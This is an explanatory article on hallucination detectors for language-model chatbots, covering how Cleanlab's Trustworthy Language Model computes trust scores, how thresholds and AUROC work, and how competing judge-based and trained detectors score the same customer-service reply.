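# Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model and Competing Hallucination Detectors

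## What hallucination detectors check and who supplies them

A hallucination detector is software that estimates how reliable a large language model's answer is. Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they make statements that sound plausible but are wrong, or that their source material doesn't support. Cleanlab, a company that three computer scientists from MIT founded in 2021, makes a detector called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). It gives each answer a trustworthiness score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for answers that are more likely to be right. Galileo, Patronus AI, Arize and Vectara have offered competing tools, and there are also several open-source packages.

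Customer service is the standard example. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model*, a guide for chatbot developers, describes a customer of a fictional online shop who asks about returning a pair of nose rings that do not fit. Customer service assistants generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents relevant to the question and a language model answers from them. The text given to the model with the question is called the context. In this example, the context is the shop's policy, which excludes undergarments, swimwear and earrings from free returns for hygiene reasons. The assistant replied that undergarments and jewellery, including nose rings, were not eligible for return. TLM gave this reply a score of 0.58, below the guide's threshold, so the customer got an apology instead.

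The policy mentions earrings but not nose rings or jewellery in general. The reply fails on faithfulness (also called groundedness), which is whether the context supports an answer. It may still pass on correctness, which is whether the answer is right for the question, because the hygiene argument applies equally to nose rings and the shop's staff might well refuse them.

The opposite failure is harder to catch. Suppose the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last month but didn't update the policy document. When another customer asks how long she has to return a coat, the assistant tells her 30 days. This answer is faithful to the document but wrong. A detector that only compares answers with the context will pass it, as designed. TLM would probably pass it too, because the model it consults is given the same outdated policy.

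Vendors use "hallucination" for failures of both correctness and faithfulness. NVIDIA defines hallucinations as plausible but incorrect responses. Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), measures consistency with a source document. A buyer therefore has to ask which failure a product detects.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector checking a live chatbot has no known correct answers to compare replies against, as a laboratory test does. It gets the question, the context and the reply, and has to produce a numerical score before the customer sees anything. Langfuse, a platform that records and evaluates what language models do in production, tells its users to pass TLM the entire original input, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and any retrieved text. Without the returns policy, TLM would score the nose-ring answer as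 if it were general knowledge.

Hallucination detectors score answers in three main ways. Uncertainty estimation measures how unsure a model is of its answer, for example by sampling more answers to see whether they agree, or by reading the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text. LLM-as-judge means prompting a language model to grade the answer. A trained detector is a model fine-tuned on labelled good and bad answers to flag the bad ones. TLM mainly uses uncertainty estimation, though it also asks a model to reflect on the answer.

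Before a score can be used, somebody has to pick a threshold below which the system blocks an answer, flags it or sends it to a person. NVIDIA's guide uses 0.7. *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), the post that launched TLM, suggests passing low-scoring questions to human staff. It cites Air Canada as the case to avoid, because the airline ended up liable for refund policies its chatbot had made up.

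Any threshold also blocks some good answers. In another of NVIDIA's scenarios, a customer asks for a telephone number and the assistant says it cannot provide one. The reply is not false, at least as far as the policy goes, but it scores 0.45 and the system blocks it. NVIDIA counts this as a success because the policy contains no contact details, but an operator might call it a false alarm. Langfuse's demonstration of TLM, which scores five trivia answers, has a clearer case. The answer that 100 years contain 3,153,600,000 seconds is right if one ignores leap days, but it scores only 0.50. By comparison, "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.99, and "March" as the third month in alphabetical order (it is December) scores 0.11. Only the Paris answer would pass NVIDIA's threshold.

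Precision and recall describe this trade-off. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a detector flags 150 answers, 80 of them wrong, the detector's precision is 80/150, or 53%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. Raising the threshold makes the detector flag more answers, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls.

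Precision also depends on how often the chatbot errs. Suppose the company switches to a better language model and only 20 answers in 1,000 are now wrong. If the detector still catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on the same fraction of correct answers (70 in 900), it will flag 16 wrong answers and about 76 correct ones. Precision drops to about 17%, even though the detector hasn't changed. A vendor's precision figure from a test set with many errors will therefore not apply to a chatbot that is mostly right.

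Published comparisons therefore often use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Athalye and colleagues give the plain definition: pick one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random, and the AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher score. In symbols, with ties counting half,

AUROC = P(score of a correct answer > score of a wrong answer).

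An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three correct answers score 0.92, 0.81 and 0.45, and two wrong ones score 0.58 and 0.30. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The measure needs no threshold, and the proportion of wrong answers does not by itself change it, so it is useful for comparing detectors whose scales differ. But it does not help an operator choose a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUROC can behave quite differently at the threshold a company uses.

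### The suppliers in late 2026

Much of any comparison written in 2025 is now out of date. Three of the five companies changed owners in 2026, and Patronus AI no longer sells a detector.

| Supplier | What it sells | Main kind of score | Licence | Owner and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | TLM, as a hosted service and as a package to run oneself | Uncertainty estimation | Package: Apache-2.0. Hosted service: commercial | Handshake, since January 2026. Future of the hosted service unclear |
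| Galileo | Evaluation, monitoring and real-time blocking | Trained detectors (Luna-2) | Commercial | Cisco. Now Splunk Agent Observability |
| Patronus AI | Simulated environments for training AI agents; formerly the Lynx detector and an evaluation service | Trained detector (Lynx), with a hosted judge | Lynx: open source. Former service: commercial | Patronus AI. Detection products retired |
| Arize | Phoenix, to run oneself, and AX, a managed service | LLM-as-judge | Phoenix: open source. AX: commercial | Dynatrace, since October 2026 |
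| Vectara | HHEM and a platform for RAG | Trained detector | HHEM-2.1-Open: open model. Fuller version: commercial | Vectara |
| DeepEval, TruLens | Packages that developers run in their own code | Mostly LLM-as-judge | Open source | Separate projects |

Cisco has bought Galileo. According to TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability*, the companies did not disclose the price and expected to close between late April and late July. Splunk, the Cisco business that took Galileo in, has since announced that the purchase is complete and renamed the product. Its selling points are cost and speed. In *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, Lin gives the seller's own claims that the small Luna-2 models avoid the cost of paying a frontier model to judge every answer, and that the system can intercept harmful output in under 200 milliseconds.

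A few months later, on 13 August, Dynatrace (2026), which sells software for monitoring IT systems, agreed to buy Arize for $915 million. *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported the completed deal on 2 October. *From Signal to PR* (AI Engineer, 2026) describes Arize's two products: Phoenix, which developers run locally or on their own servers, and Arize AX, which adds managed infrastructure and evaluates live traffic. At Splunk and Dynatrace, hallucination scoring becomes one function of a much larger monitoring suite, which suits companies that already use the suite but may not suit those that only want a score.

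Patronus AI no longer offers hallucination detection. It built its name partly on Lynx, an open model from 2024 for detecting hallucinations in RAG, and on HaluBench, a test set of 15,000 samples released with it. On its *Lynx* page, the company now describes its evaluation platform as "retired and no longer offered" and Lynx as retired too, though the research paper remains public. The company now builds simulated software environments for training AI agents, and sets out its plan in *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World’s Intelligence*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that revenue had grown fifteenfold in a year, citing Glenn Solomon, a managing director at Notable Capital, which invested in the Series B. NVIDIA's *Patronus Evaluate API Integration* still explains how to connect a chatbot to the Patronus service, which Patronus has withdrawn.

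Vectara is the only one of the five companies whose publications still centre on hallucination detection. It offers an open version of HHEM, called HHEM-2.1-Open, and says it has a commercial version inside its own platform. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives 0.5 as Vectara's recommended threshold. This isn't comparable to the 0.7 in NVIDIA's guide, because HHEM scores consistency with a source and TLM scores trust in the answer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on a companion product, the Hallucination Corrector, which Vectara says cut hallucination rates to about 0.9% in its own initial tests. Vectara has also moved beyond HHEM for ranking language models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, an LLM-as-judge method that the company developed because of the limits of existing detectors.

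VIPS lists the free packages DeepEval, TruLens and Phoenix as open-source alternatives to Patronus. "Open source" is a loose label in this market, so a company that plans to resell or modify a package should read the licence. Free packages that use a language model as a judge still incur the cost of calling that model for every answer they grade.

### Cleanlab's product and its sale

Cleanlab, which began with software that finds errors in datasets, launched TLM on 25 April 2024. Customers could use TLM in place of a language model and get back an answer with a score, or keep their existing model and have TLM score its answers. Either way, TLM calls a base model, an ordinary language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, several times for each score. The extra calls add expense and delay, and Athalye and colleagues recommended TLM mainly for high-stakes uses.

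Because TLM could score any model's output, other companies could build it into their own products. NVIDIA supports it in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for enforcing rules on what a chatbot may say. Langfuse publishes instructions for attaching TLM scores to recorded conversations, and LlamaIndex, a framework for building RAG systems, has had a Cleanlab connector. TLM is therefore both a component of other platforms and a competitor to them. For example, *Manage evaluators with the stable API* (Wochinger, 2026) describes Langfuse's own LLM-as-judge evaluators, which its customers could use instead of TLM.

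For most of its life, TLM was a hosted service with private scoring code. On 17 December 2025, Cleanlab created a public repository for it, *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence. Cleanlab changed owners six weeks later.

TechCrunch first reported on 28 January 2026 that Handshake had bought Cleanlab. Handshake started in 2013 as a hiring platform for graduates and had recently begun supplying human-labelled data to AI developers. Temkin (2026), in *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others*, described the deal as primarily a way to acquire talent, with nine key employees, including the founders, joining Handshake's research organisation. Cleanlab's chief executive, Northcutt (2026), wrote in *Letter from the CEO* that the team's "singular focus" would be research on high-quality data for training frontier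 models. He told business customers that the company would now tackle unreliable AI "upstream", in the training data. He promised that Cleanlab's data-centric package, which cleans datasets and is separate from TLM, would stay open source under Apache-2.0. Northcutt listed technology for evaluating language models among the assets Handshake was acquiring, but he did not say what would happen to the hosted TLM service.

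It is unclear whether that service still takes new customers. Cleanlab's documentation, *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, remains online with a quickstart tutorial for the API. Langfuse still links to a free trial, and Cleanlab's listing for the hosted service's Python client offers a free API key. But these pages can stay up long after a company stops selling, and none of them is a commitment from Handshake. The client's MIT licence covers only the code that sends requests to the service, so it wouldn't protect customers if the service closed. A prospective customer should ask Handshake to confirm in writing whether the service is open to new customers and how long it will run.

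The open package avoids that dependence, but its upkeep is also in doubt. The Python release, Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, is at version 0.0.3, a number developers normally give to early software. An index lists the repository's last change as 15 January 2026, with 19 issues open, but the index last refreshed that entry the same day, so any later changes would not appear there. The repository's commit history will show whether work continued after the sale. Even if the work has stopped, the Apache licence lets a team keep a copy and repair it, though the team would need engineers who can maintain the scoring code and an account with a supplier of base models.

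## How Cleanlab's trustworthiness score is computed

TLM's scoring grew out of BSDetector, a method that two Cleanlab researchers described in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023). BSDetector is designed to score answers from any language model, including those available only through an API, which accepts prompts and returns text. An outsider cannot inspect or retrain such a model but can send it more prompts. BSDetector uses these to sample more answers to the same question and to have the model assess its original answer.

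### From samples to a score

The method starts from the answer the model gave at temperature 0, the setting at which its output varies least. It then sends the question five more times at temperature 1.0, which lets the wording and sometimes the content vary. These five prompts also ask for a step-by-step analysis before the answer. Chen and Mueller tried other ways to vary the answers, such as adding made-up context or telling the model to adopt a persona, but the step-by-step prompt worked best.

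BSDetector compares each new answer with the original in two ways. A small natural language inference model, which is a classifier that judges whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither, estimates the probability p of a contradiction. Chen and Mueller chose contradiction over general similarity because a model can word the same answer in many ways without being unsure of it. The classifier's output can depend on which statement comes first, so BSDetector runs it in both orders and averages. For sample i,

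s_i = ½[(1 − p_i) + (1 − p_i′)],

where p_i′ is the probability with the order reversed. The classifier can be unreliable on one-word answers, so BSDetector adds an exact-match term, r_i, which is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 if they are not. Together they give

o_i = 0.8 s_i + 0.2 r_i,

and the average of the five o_i values is the observed consistency, O.

The other component is self-reflection. Chen and Mueller found that models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 nearly always answered above 90, which is no help in ranking answers. BSDetector instead shows the model the question and the proposed answer and offers three choices: correct, incorrect or not sure. It then asks whether the model is really sure, with the same choices. "Correct" counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and S is the average of the two replies. The final score is

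C = 0.7 O + 0.3 S.

Chen and Mueller write that the last weight, 0.7, should be larger the more one trusts the model's self-reflection, but in their formula it multiplies consistency, so raising it makes reflection count for less. CVS Health's *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)*, the guide to an open-source package that includes BSDetector, gives weights of 0.56 for contradiction, 0.14 for exact match and 0.30 for reflection. These are the formula's weights multiplied out, so the error is probably in Chen and Mueller's description.

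To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a shop accepts returns of full-price items for 30 days and sale items for 14. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat she bought in the sale, and the chatbot answers "14 days". Four of the five sampled answers agree with this (s = 0.95 and r = 1 for each), and the fifth is "30 days" (s = 0.10, r = 0). When asked twice to reflect on its answer, the model replies "correct" the first time and "not sure" the second.

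- Each agreeing sample: o = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96
- The dissenting sample: o = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08
- Consistency: O = (4 × 0.96 + 0.08) / 5 = 0.784
- Reflection: S = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75
- Score: C = 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.774

In the earlier case of the outdated returns policy, if all five samples repeat the chatbot's wrong answer, O is 0.96. If the model approves the answer both times on reflection, C is 0.972, well above the score of the correct answer about the sale coat. If it rejects the answer both times, C is still 0.672. The method can miss such errors because it measures whether a model is unsure, and a model can be wrong without being unsure. Chen and Mueller knew that a model might repeat the same nonsense every time, and they included reflection partly to catch this, but the same model does the reflecting, using the same document.

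The confusion over the weight matters most in this case, because under the published formula a company with a threshold of 0.6 would send the customer an answer that the model itself had twice marked incorrect. With the weights swapped, the two rejections would lower the score to 0.288, below the threshold.

Long answers also have a lower maximum score. Two paragraphs almost never match word for word, so r_i is 0 for nearly every sample and O cannot exceed 0.8. C is then at most 0.86, even with perfect agreement and full approval on reflection. A threshold that works for one-word answers would therefore be too strict for paragraphs.

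### The 2023 experiments

Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector on two OpenAI models that are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for showing which parts of the method accounted for its performance. They used four question sets: GSM8K and SVAMP (school maths problems), CSQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions) and TriviaQA (trivia). The AUROC figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were as follows.

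| Version | GSM8K | SVAMP | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector, 5 samples | 0.951 | 0.927 | 0.769 | 0.817 |
| BSDetector, 10 samples | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.802 | 0.814 |
| Without the step-by-step prompt | 0.837 | 0.882 | 0.665 | 0.792 |
| Word overlap as the comparison | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.857 | 0.650 |
| Reflection alone | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.506 | 0.655 |
| Plain resampling | 0.660 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.689 |

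"Plain resampling" leaves out the step-by-step prompt, the reflection and the exact-match term. The full method beat both plain resampling and reflection alone on every dataset, so resampling and reflection seem to catch different errors. Doubling the number of samples helped little except on CSQA.

Removing the step-by-step prompt lowered BSDetector's performance by 0.114 on GSM8K and 0.104 on CSQA. Chen and Mueller attribute this to the greater variety of answers that the prompt produces. In maths, the prompt probably also helped by making those answers more accurate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's original answers to GSM8K were right only 47% of the time, and a model that works through a problem step by step usually does better than one that answers at once, so BSDetector may have been comparing the original answers with better ones. Consistent with this, when Chen and Mueller generated five candidate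 answers and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy rose from 47.47% to 69.44% on GSM8K but only from 72.72% to 73.22% on CSQA. The procedure took ten times the computation of a single answer.

CSQA is also an exception in that counting shared words worked better than checking for contradictions, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.769 for the full method. Its answers are short choices from a list. Two different choices share few words, and the classifier is weakest on such answers. On TriviaQA, where answers are open-ended, word overlap did far worse than the full method. The best way to compare answers depends on the kind of answer, and TLM later made the comparison method a setting.

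Chen and Mueller also used BSDetector to score a model's verdicts on other answers. GPT-4 marked TriviaQA answers as correct or incorrect and was right 83.67% of the time. Overall accuracy rose faster when people redid the verdicts with the lowest BSDetector scores than when they redid verdicts picked at random.

### What TLM changed

Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* describes TLM as based on the company's published research, but the product has more parts and settings than BSDetector.

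TLM also uses token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities takes little compute and gives a measure of how sure the model was of its wording. This measure is weak on its own. In Chen and Mueller's tests of OpenAI's older Text-Davinci-003, it scored between 0.490 and 0.708, while BSDetector scored between 0.743 and 0.936. TLM uses token statistics as one input among several, and only when it generates the answer itself. The same answer can therefore get different scores depending on which TLM function a developer calls.

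The method for comparing samples has also changed. In Cleanlab's reference for the hosted service, natural language inference is the default, and the alternatives are word overlap, embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and two model-based comparisons. The open package has no natural language inference option. According to *Types*, a Cleanlab reference page for the package's code, the package uses a model-based comparison of statements for ordinary questions, embeddings for classification and word overlap for structured data. For RAG it uses the "code" measure, which is designed for comparing program code, according to the hosted documentation. This choice may be deliberate, but a team using the package for RAG should test the alternatives.

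Users can also add their own criteria in plain language. The online shop from the nose-ring example could ask for a separate score for whether a reply goes beyond the wording of the returns policy, the faithfulness failure that a general trust score may miss. Cleanlab also offers a calibrated version for the hosted service, which adjusts trust scores to fit ratings a team has already given its own examples.

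TLM can return an explanation with a score. In an example from its 2024 documentation, Cleanlab scored a joke reply to a question about whether language models dream of electric sheep. The explanation contained the model's criticism of the reply, followed by a contradictory answer the model had produced when sampled, which a human reviewer can use directly.

TLM's current weights are less clear. Cleanlab's *Config*, the settings page for the open package, lists consistency samples, reflection prompts and an optional score for the prompt itself, but gives no numerical weights. The 0.7 and 0.3 may no longer apply. In Cleanlab's *Quickstart* for the package, the false answer that February is the first month of the year scores about 0.00000003. BSDetector's formula could produce a number that small only if the classifier were certain of a contradiction to seven decimal places, on average across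 the samples. The package probably combines its parts in some other way, and a buyer who needs to know how could have an engineer read the scoring code.

### Model calls, money and delay

BSDetector makes eight calls to the language model: one for the answer, five for the samples and two for reflection. The number of calls TLM makes depends on its quality preset, a group of settings that balances reliability against cost. The table below lists the hosted service's presets. The last column is an estimate that assumes one reflection call per candidate answer and, as in BSDetector, one set of samples shared by all candidates.

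| Preset | Candidate answers | Consistency samples | Reflection | Calls to answer and score, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | No | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 4 | Yes | 6 |
| Medium (default) | 1 | 8 | Yes | 10 |
| High | 4 | 8 | Yes | 16 |
| Best | 6 | 8 | Yes | 20 |

When the base preset scores an answer from another system, it still needs a model call because it uses a form of reflection, though one that takes less compute. Presets that take samples may need more calls for the model-based comparisons.

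Each call resends the whole prompt, which is expensive in RAG because the prompt includes the retrieved documents. With a 3,000-token prompt, a 200-token answer, and invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, one answer costs $0.0038, so 100,000 answers a month cost $380. Making ten calls of similar size per answer raises the bill to $3,800. The real cost could be higher because step-by-step samples are longer than plain answers, or lower if the model's supplier discounts repeated text. Users of the open package pay that supplier directly, and its invoices are a better guide to cost than the package's own usage record, which in the *Quickstart* example counts only the tokens of the original answer and is empty when TLM scores an answer from elsewhere.

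Delay need not grow as fast as cost, because the samples are independent and can run at the same time. Cleanlab suggests reducing delay further by using a lower preset, a smaller base model, less reasoning, or word overlap as the comparison. It also suggests showing the customer the answer immediately and adding the score when it arrives. This leaves time to add a warning label but not to block the answer, which the customer has already read.

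TLM Lite reduces the cost by having a strong model write the answer and a cheaper one score it. If the scoring model costs a tenth as much per token, the $3,800 in the example falls to about $720. Goh (2024), in *TLM Lite*, tested this with GPT-4o writing the answers and GPT-4o mini scoring them. Compared with using GPT-4o for both, AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.746 on TriviaQA, from 0.850 to 0.771 on ARC (school multiple-choice questions) and from 0.722 to 0.668 on a set of medical diagnoses. It barely changed on the two maths sets. TLM Lite still beat asking GPT-4o mini once to rate the answer from 1 to 5, which had an AUROC between 0.424 and 0.692.

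Goh reported an AUROC of only 0.659 for full TLM on GSM8K with GPT-4o, whereas Athalye and colleagues had reported 0.994 with GPT-4. GPT-4 had solved fewer than half of those problems, so many of its mistakes were probably hasty ones that step-by-step samples expose. Whatever the reason, a high AUROC with one base model doesn't reliably predict a high AUROC with another.

The most expensive presets probably do not give better scores, either. Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage* tutorial ranks "best" as the most accurate for scoring, followed by "high" and "medium". But in the hosted service's reference, Cleanlab advises users who only want scores to ignore "best" and "high" because they are no more reliable than the cheaper presets. The reference is more consistent with the settings, because all three presets take eight samples and use reflection, while the more expensive ones generate more candidate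 answers.

### Why thresholds do not carry over

Cleanlab warns users not to compare the size of scores from different presets, although each preset's ranking of answers remains comparable. For example, under BSDetector's formula, if all five samples agree with an answer (O = 0.96) but the model replies "not sure" to both reflection questions (S = 0.5), the full score is 0.822. A setting that used less compute by skipping the samples and relying on reflection alone would give 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, the answer would pass only under the full setting.

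Changing the base model or the comparison method can also shift the scores, so a company should choose its settings before its threshold. Cleanlab usually treats scores below 0.7 as low and scores above 0.9 as high, but says the interpretation depends on the use, especially for scores in between. Scores also vary a little from run to run because they come from random samples. The hosted service stores results for up to 30 days, so a team that repeats a test to see how stable the scores are may get the stored score instead of a new one.

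### What the base model does not know

Cleanlab describes the score as an estimate of the uncertainty in the user's own language model, which is accurate only when the same model writes and scores the answer. When TLM scores an answer from another system, it measures whether its own base model would have given the same answer. A correct answer from a stronger or newer model can score low because the base model could not have produced it.

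An example in *Advanced Usage* shows this dependence. TLM was asked for the ISBN (the number that identifies a published book) of R. F. Kuang's novel *Katabasis*. It gave a number and scored it at 0.407. In the explanation, the base model wrote that *Katabasis* did not appear to be a known book by Kuang and that the question might be based on fictional information, but the novel came out in 2025. Without looking the number up, the model also assigned it to *Yellowface*, another Kuang novel, and linked its prefix to Penguin Random House, although HarperCollins published *Yellowface*.

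The low score was still useful, because a model with no training data about a book is likely to make up its ISBN. But the same gap in training data would also lower the score of a correct ISBN. Cleanlab advises users to treat an odd explanation as strong evidence that the answer is untrustworthy. That is reasonable if the same model wrote the answer and the explanation. If a newer model or a search tool supplied the answer, an odd explanation may only mean that the scoring model is out of date.

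The practical remedies are to include the relevant source text in the prompt, so the base model doesn't have to rely on memory, and to use a recent base model. The open package defaults to GPT-4.1 mini, and the newest OpenAI model Cleanlab recommends in its FAQ is GPT-5, from August 2025. The package calls models through LiteLLM, a library that provides a common interface to models from many suppliers, so a team can probably switch to a newer one, though it would then have to set its threshold again.

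## How judge-based and trained detectors score the same answer

TLM has a model answer the question again and compares the answers. Most competitors check only the original answer, usually against the context. An invented example shows how each works.

Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, except on sale items. A customer writes that she bought a lamp in the sale last week and asks if she can get a refund. The chatbot replies, "Yes, you can get a refund. We give refunds within 30 days of purchase." The first sentence is wrong, and the second leaves out the exception. If the policy document is up to date, the reply is both unfaithful to the document and incorrect, so every detector should flag it. The scores below for this reply are illustrative.

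### One prompt to a judge

The simplest judge gets the policy, the question and the reply in one prompt and returns a grade. In a typical example from Sardana's *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), the model writes a short explanation and then rates from 1 to 5 its confidence that the answer is good and accurate. A capable judge would give the lamp reply a 1 or a 2 because of the sale exclusion. Sardana points out that the judge is itself a language model, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the chatbot.

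Arize's Phoenix uses a judge that gives a verdict instead of a rating. Its older prompt told the judge to reply with only "factual" or "hallucinated", which left no room for reasoning. Arize's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 2.9.0 of the evaluation package, from 2 February, deprecated that evaluator and added one for faithfulness. The new evaluator compares one reply with one block of context and returns 1.0 for faithful or 0.0 for unfaithful, so the lamp reply would get 0.0.

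Phoenix now has another evaluator under the old name. According to Arize's documentation page *Hallucination*, it checks a reply against the whole conversation, including any tool results, and returns a label, an explanation and a score. A score of 1.0 means hallucinated and 0.0 means grounded, so the lamp reply would get 1.0. A team that records both evaluators' scores has to reverse one before comparing them.

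The conversation evaluator doesn't count the chatbot's own earlier messages as evidence. If the chatbot had already told the customer that all lamps were refundable, that message would not support the same claim in a later answer. This works only if the developer labels who wrote each message. Otherwise, the evaluator could treat the chatbot's earlier claim as shop policy.

An operator can't adjust a threshold on either Phoenix evaluator, because each has only two possible scores. To catch more errors or reduce false alarms, the operator has to change the prompt or the judge model.

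G-Eval, which developers can run through the DeepEval package, adds a planning step. The developer describes the quality to assess, such as factual correctness, and a model turns the description into a list of checks before grading the reply. For the lamp, the checks might be to find the policy's conditions, see whether the purchase meets them and compare the result with the reply. That could produce a score of 0.1. If the checks only covered whether each fact appears in the policy, the 30-day sentence would pass and the judge might miss the exception. The original G-Eval also weights the possible grades by their token probabilities, which gives finer scores than whole numbers.

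DeepEval's separate hallucination metric measures how far a reply contradicts the context, and worse replies get higher scores. In *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*, Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024) subtracted the score from 1 to make it comparable with those of other detectors. The lamp reply might get 1.0, or 0 after the subtraction. Because the metric looks for contradictions, it can miss made-up details that the context doesn't address. For example, if the policy gave no timetable, the chatbot could promise a customer with a valid claim that her money would arrive in three days without contradicting the policy.

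### Splitting the answer into claims

RAGAS, an open-source package for evaluating RAG systems, computes faithfulness in two steps. A model first breaks the reply into short statements without seeing the context. It then gets the statements and the context, but not the original reply, and marks whether each statement is consistent with the context. The score is the share of consistent statements.

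The lamp reply might become two statements: the customer can get a refund, and the shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. If the model rejects the first and accepts the second, the score is 1/2, or 0.5. If the chatbot had added three sentences about opening hours that the context supported, the score would rise to 4/5, or 0.8, even though the reply would still wrongly promise the customer a refund.

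The reply could even get a perfect score. The first statement no longer mentions that the lamp was a sale item, so a model comparing it with the policy might accept it. Galileo found a similar failure in a medical example. A chatbot had listed three risk factors for infection as findings of "the second case-controlled study". The documents mentioned all three factors, but not as findings of that study. RAGAS split the answer into four statements, none of which linked the factors to the study, and gave it a score of 1.0. Galileo used the example to promote its own method, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

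RAGAS also has trouble with answers that contain little to split. In Galileo's tests it always gave 0 to refusals such as "I don't know", even when the documents lacked the answer. Goh and colleagues, who worked at Cleanlab, found that it returned no score for 83.5% of examples in FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts where many answers are single numbers, and for 58.9% in DROP, which tests reasoning over Wikipedia passages. Adding a full stop to answers that lacked one and using a newer model almost eliminated the missing scores. An operator still has to decide whether to send the customer a reply that has no score.

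For each sentence in the answer, TruLens has a model quote the supporting part of the context and rate the overlap from 0 to 10. It then averages the ratings and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. Both lamp sentences overlap heavily with the policy's 30-day rule, so they might get 7 and 9, for a score of 0.8. Overlap is a poor guide here because the error is the omission of a few words. Galileo also objects that TruLens doesn't tell the model what separates a 7 from an 8, and reports that ratings varied widely when it repeated the same test.

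### Asking the judge several times

Galileo's own method, ChainPoll, judges the whole reply repeatedly, typically five times. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) describes using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which reasons step by step and then answers yes or no to whether the reply contains a hallucination. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so the lamp reply gets 0.8 if four of the five judgements flag it.

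Galileo's product reverses the scale. Its context adherence metric measures whether the documents support the reply, so one "yes" out of three gives 0.333, and a low score is bad. Splunk's *Context Adherence*, the metric's current documentation, describes the same scale. A threshold taken from the 2023 paper would therefore block good replies and pass bad ones.

The number of judgements also limits the possible scores. With three, the score can only be 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1, so a threshold of 0.7 requires a unanimous verdict. With five, a reply can score 0.8 and pass despite one objection. Galileo's *Customize ChainPoll-powered metrics* lets users change both the judge model and the number of judgements. More judgements cost more, but the cost rises less than proportionally because OpenAI charges for the prompt only once when Galileo requests several responses together.

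ChainPoll and TLM both sample a model repeatedly, but ChainPoll samples verdicts on the reply, while TLM samples new answers to the question. In the lamp example, ChainPoll would show the judge the chatbot's "yes" every time. TLM would send the policy and question again without the reply. If four of the five new answers were "No, we don't refund sale items", they would contradict the original and lower its score. TLM also has a separate reflection step, which is closer to ChainPoll's method.

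This difference matters when a question has several good answers. If the customer asks for a lamp recommendation and the shop stocks ten suitable lamps, TLM's samples may name different ones and lower the score of a good suggestion, while a ChainPoll judge can approve it every time. But a judge may also approve a fluent reply that it would not have written itself. TLM's samples are generated without that reply in the prompt, so it can't influence them.

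ChainPoll's adherence version checks a reply against documents, while its correctness version looks for false claims about the world and can work without documents. For the lamp, the correctness version would help little without the policy, since a model has no other source for this shop's rules. Both versions can show a user the judge's reasoning. Friel and Sanyal accept that this text may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but they argue that sound reasoning is still useful to the reader.

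### Trained models that judge the whole answer

Vectara's HHEM takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns the probability that the hypothesis is consistent with the premise. Vectara trained it on contexts and replies from various language models to separate hallucinated replies from correct ones. In Sardana's example for version 2.1, the premise "I am in the United States" and the hypothesis "I am in California" score 0.3. The hypothesis could be true, but the premise doesn't establish it.

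For the lamp, the hypothesis is the chatbot's reply, and the premise should be the policy plus the customer's question. HHEM might then score the reply 0.2. If the premise is only the policy, the score might rise to 0.7, because the shop does refund full-price items and "you can get a refund" doesn't contradict the policy. Sardana found that adding the question improved HHEM's results. HHEM doesn't explain its scores, but the open version is small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor.

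Patronus AI's Lynx, now retired, is much larger, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Both were fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3 Instruct. According to Sardana, the training data included labelled answers about Covid-19 research, other medical research, company accounts and Wikipedia passages. Lynx gets the question, the document and the answer, writes out its reasoning, and ends with PASS or FAIL. Under its prompt, the answer must not contradict the document or add anything to it, so the lamp reply should get FAIL. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller version needs about 16 GB of memory for the model alone. The larger needs about 140 GB, which usually means several data-centre graphics processors (GPUs).

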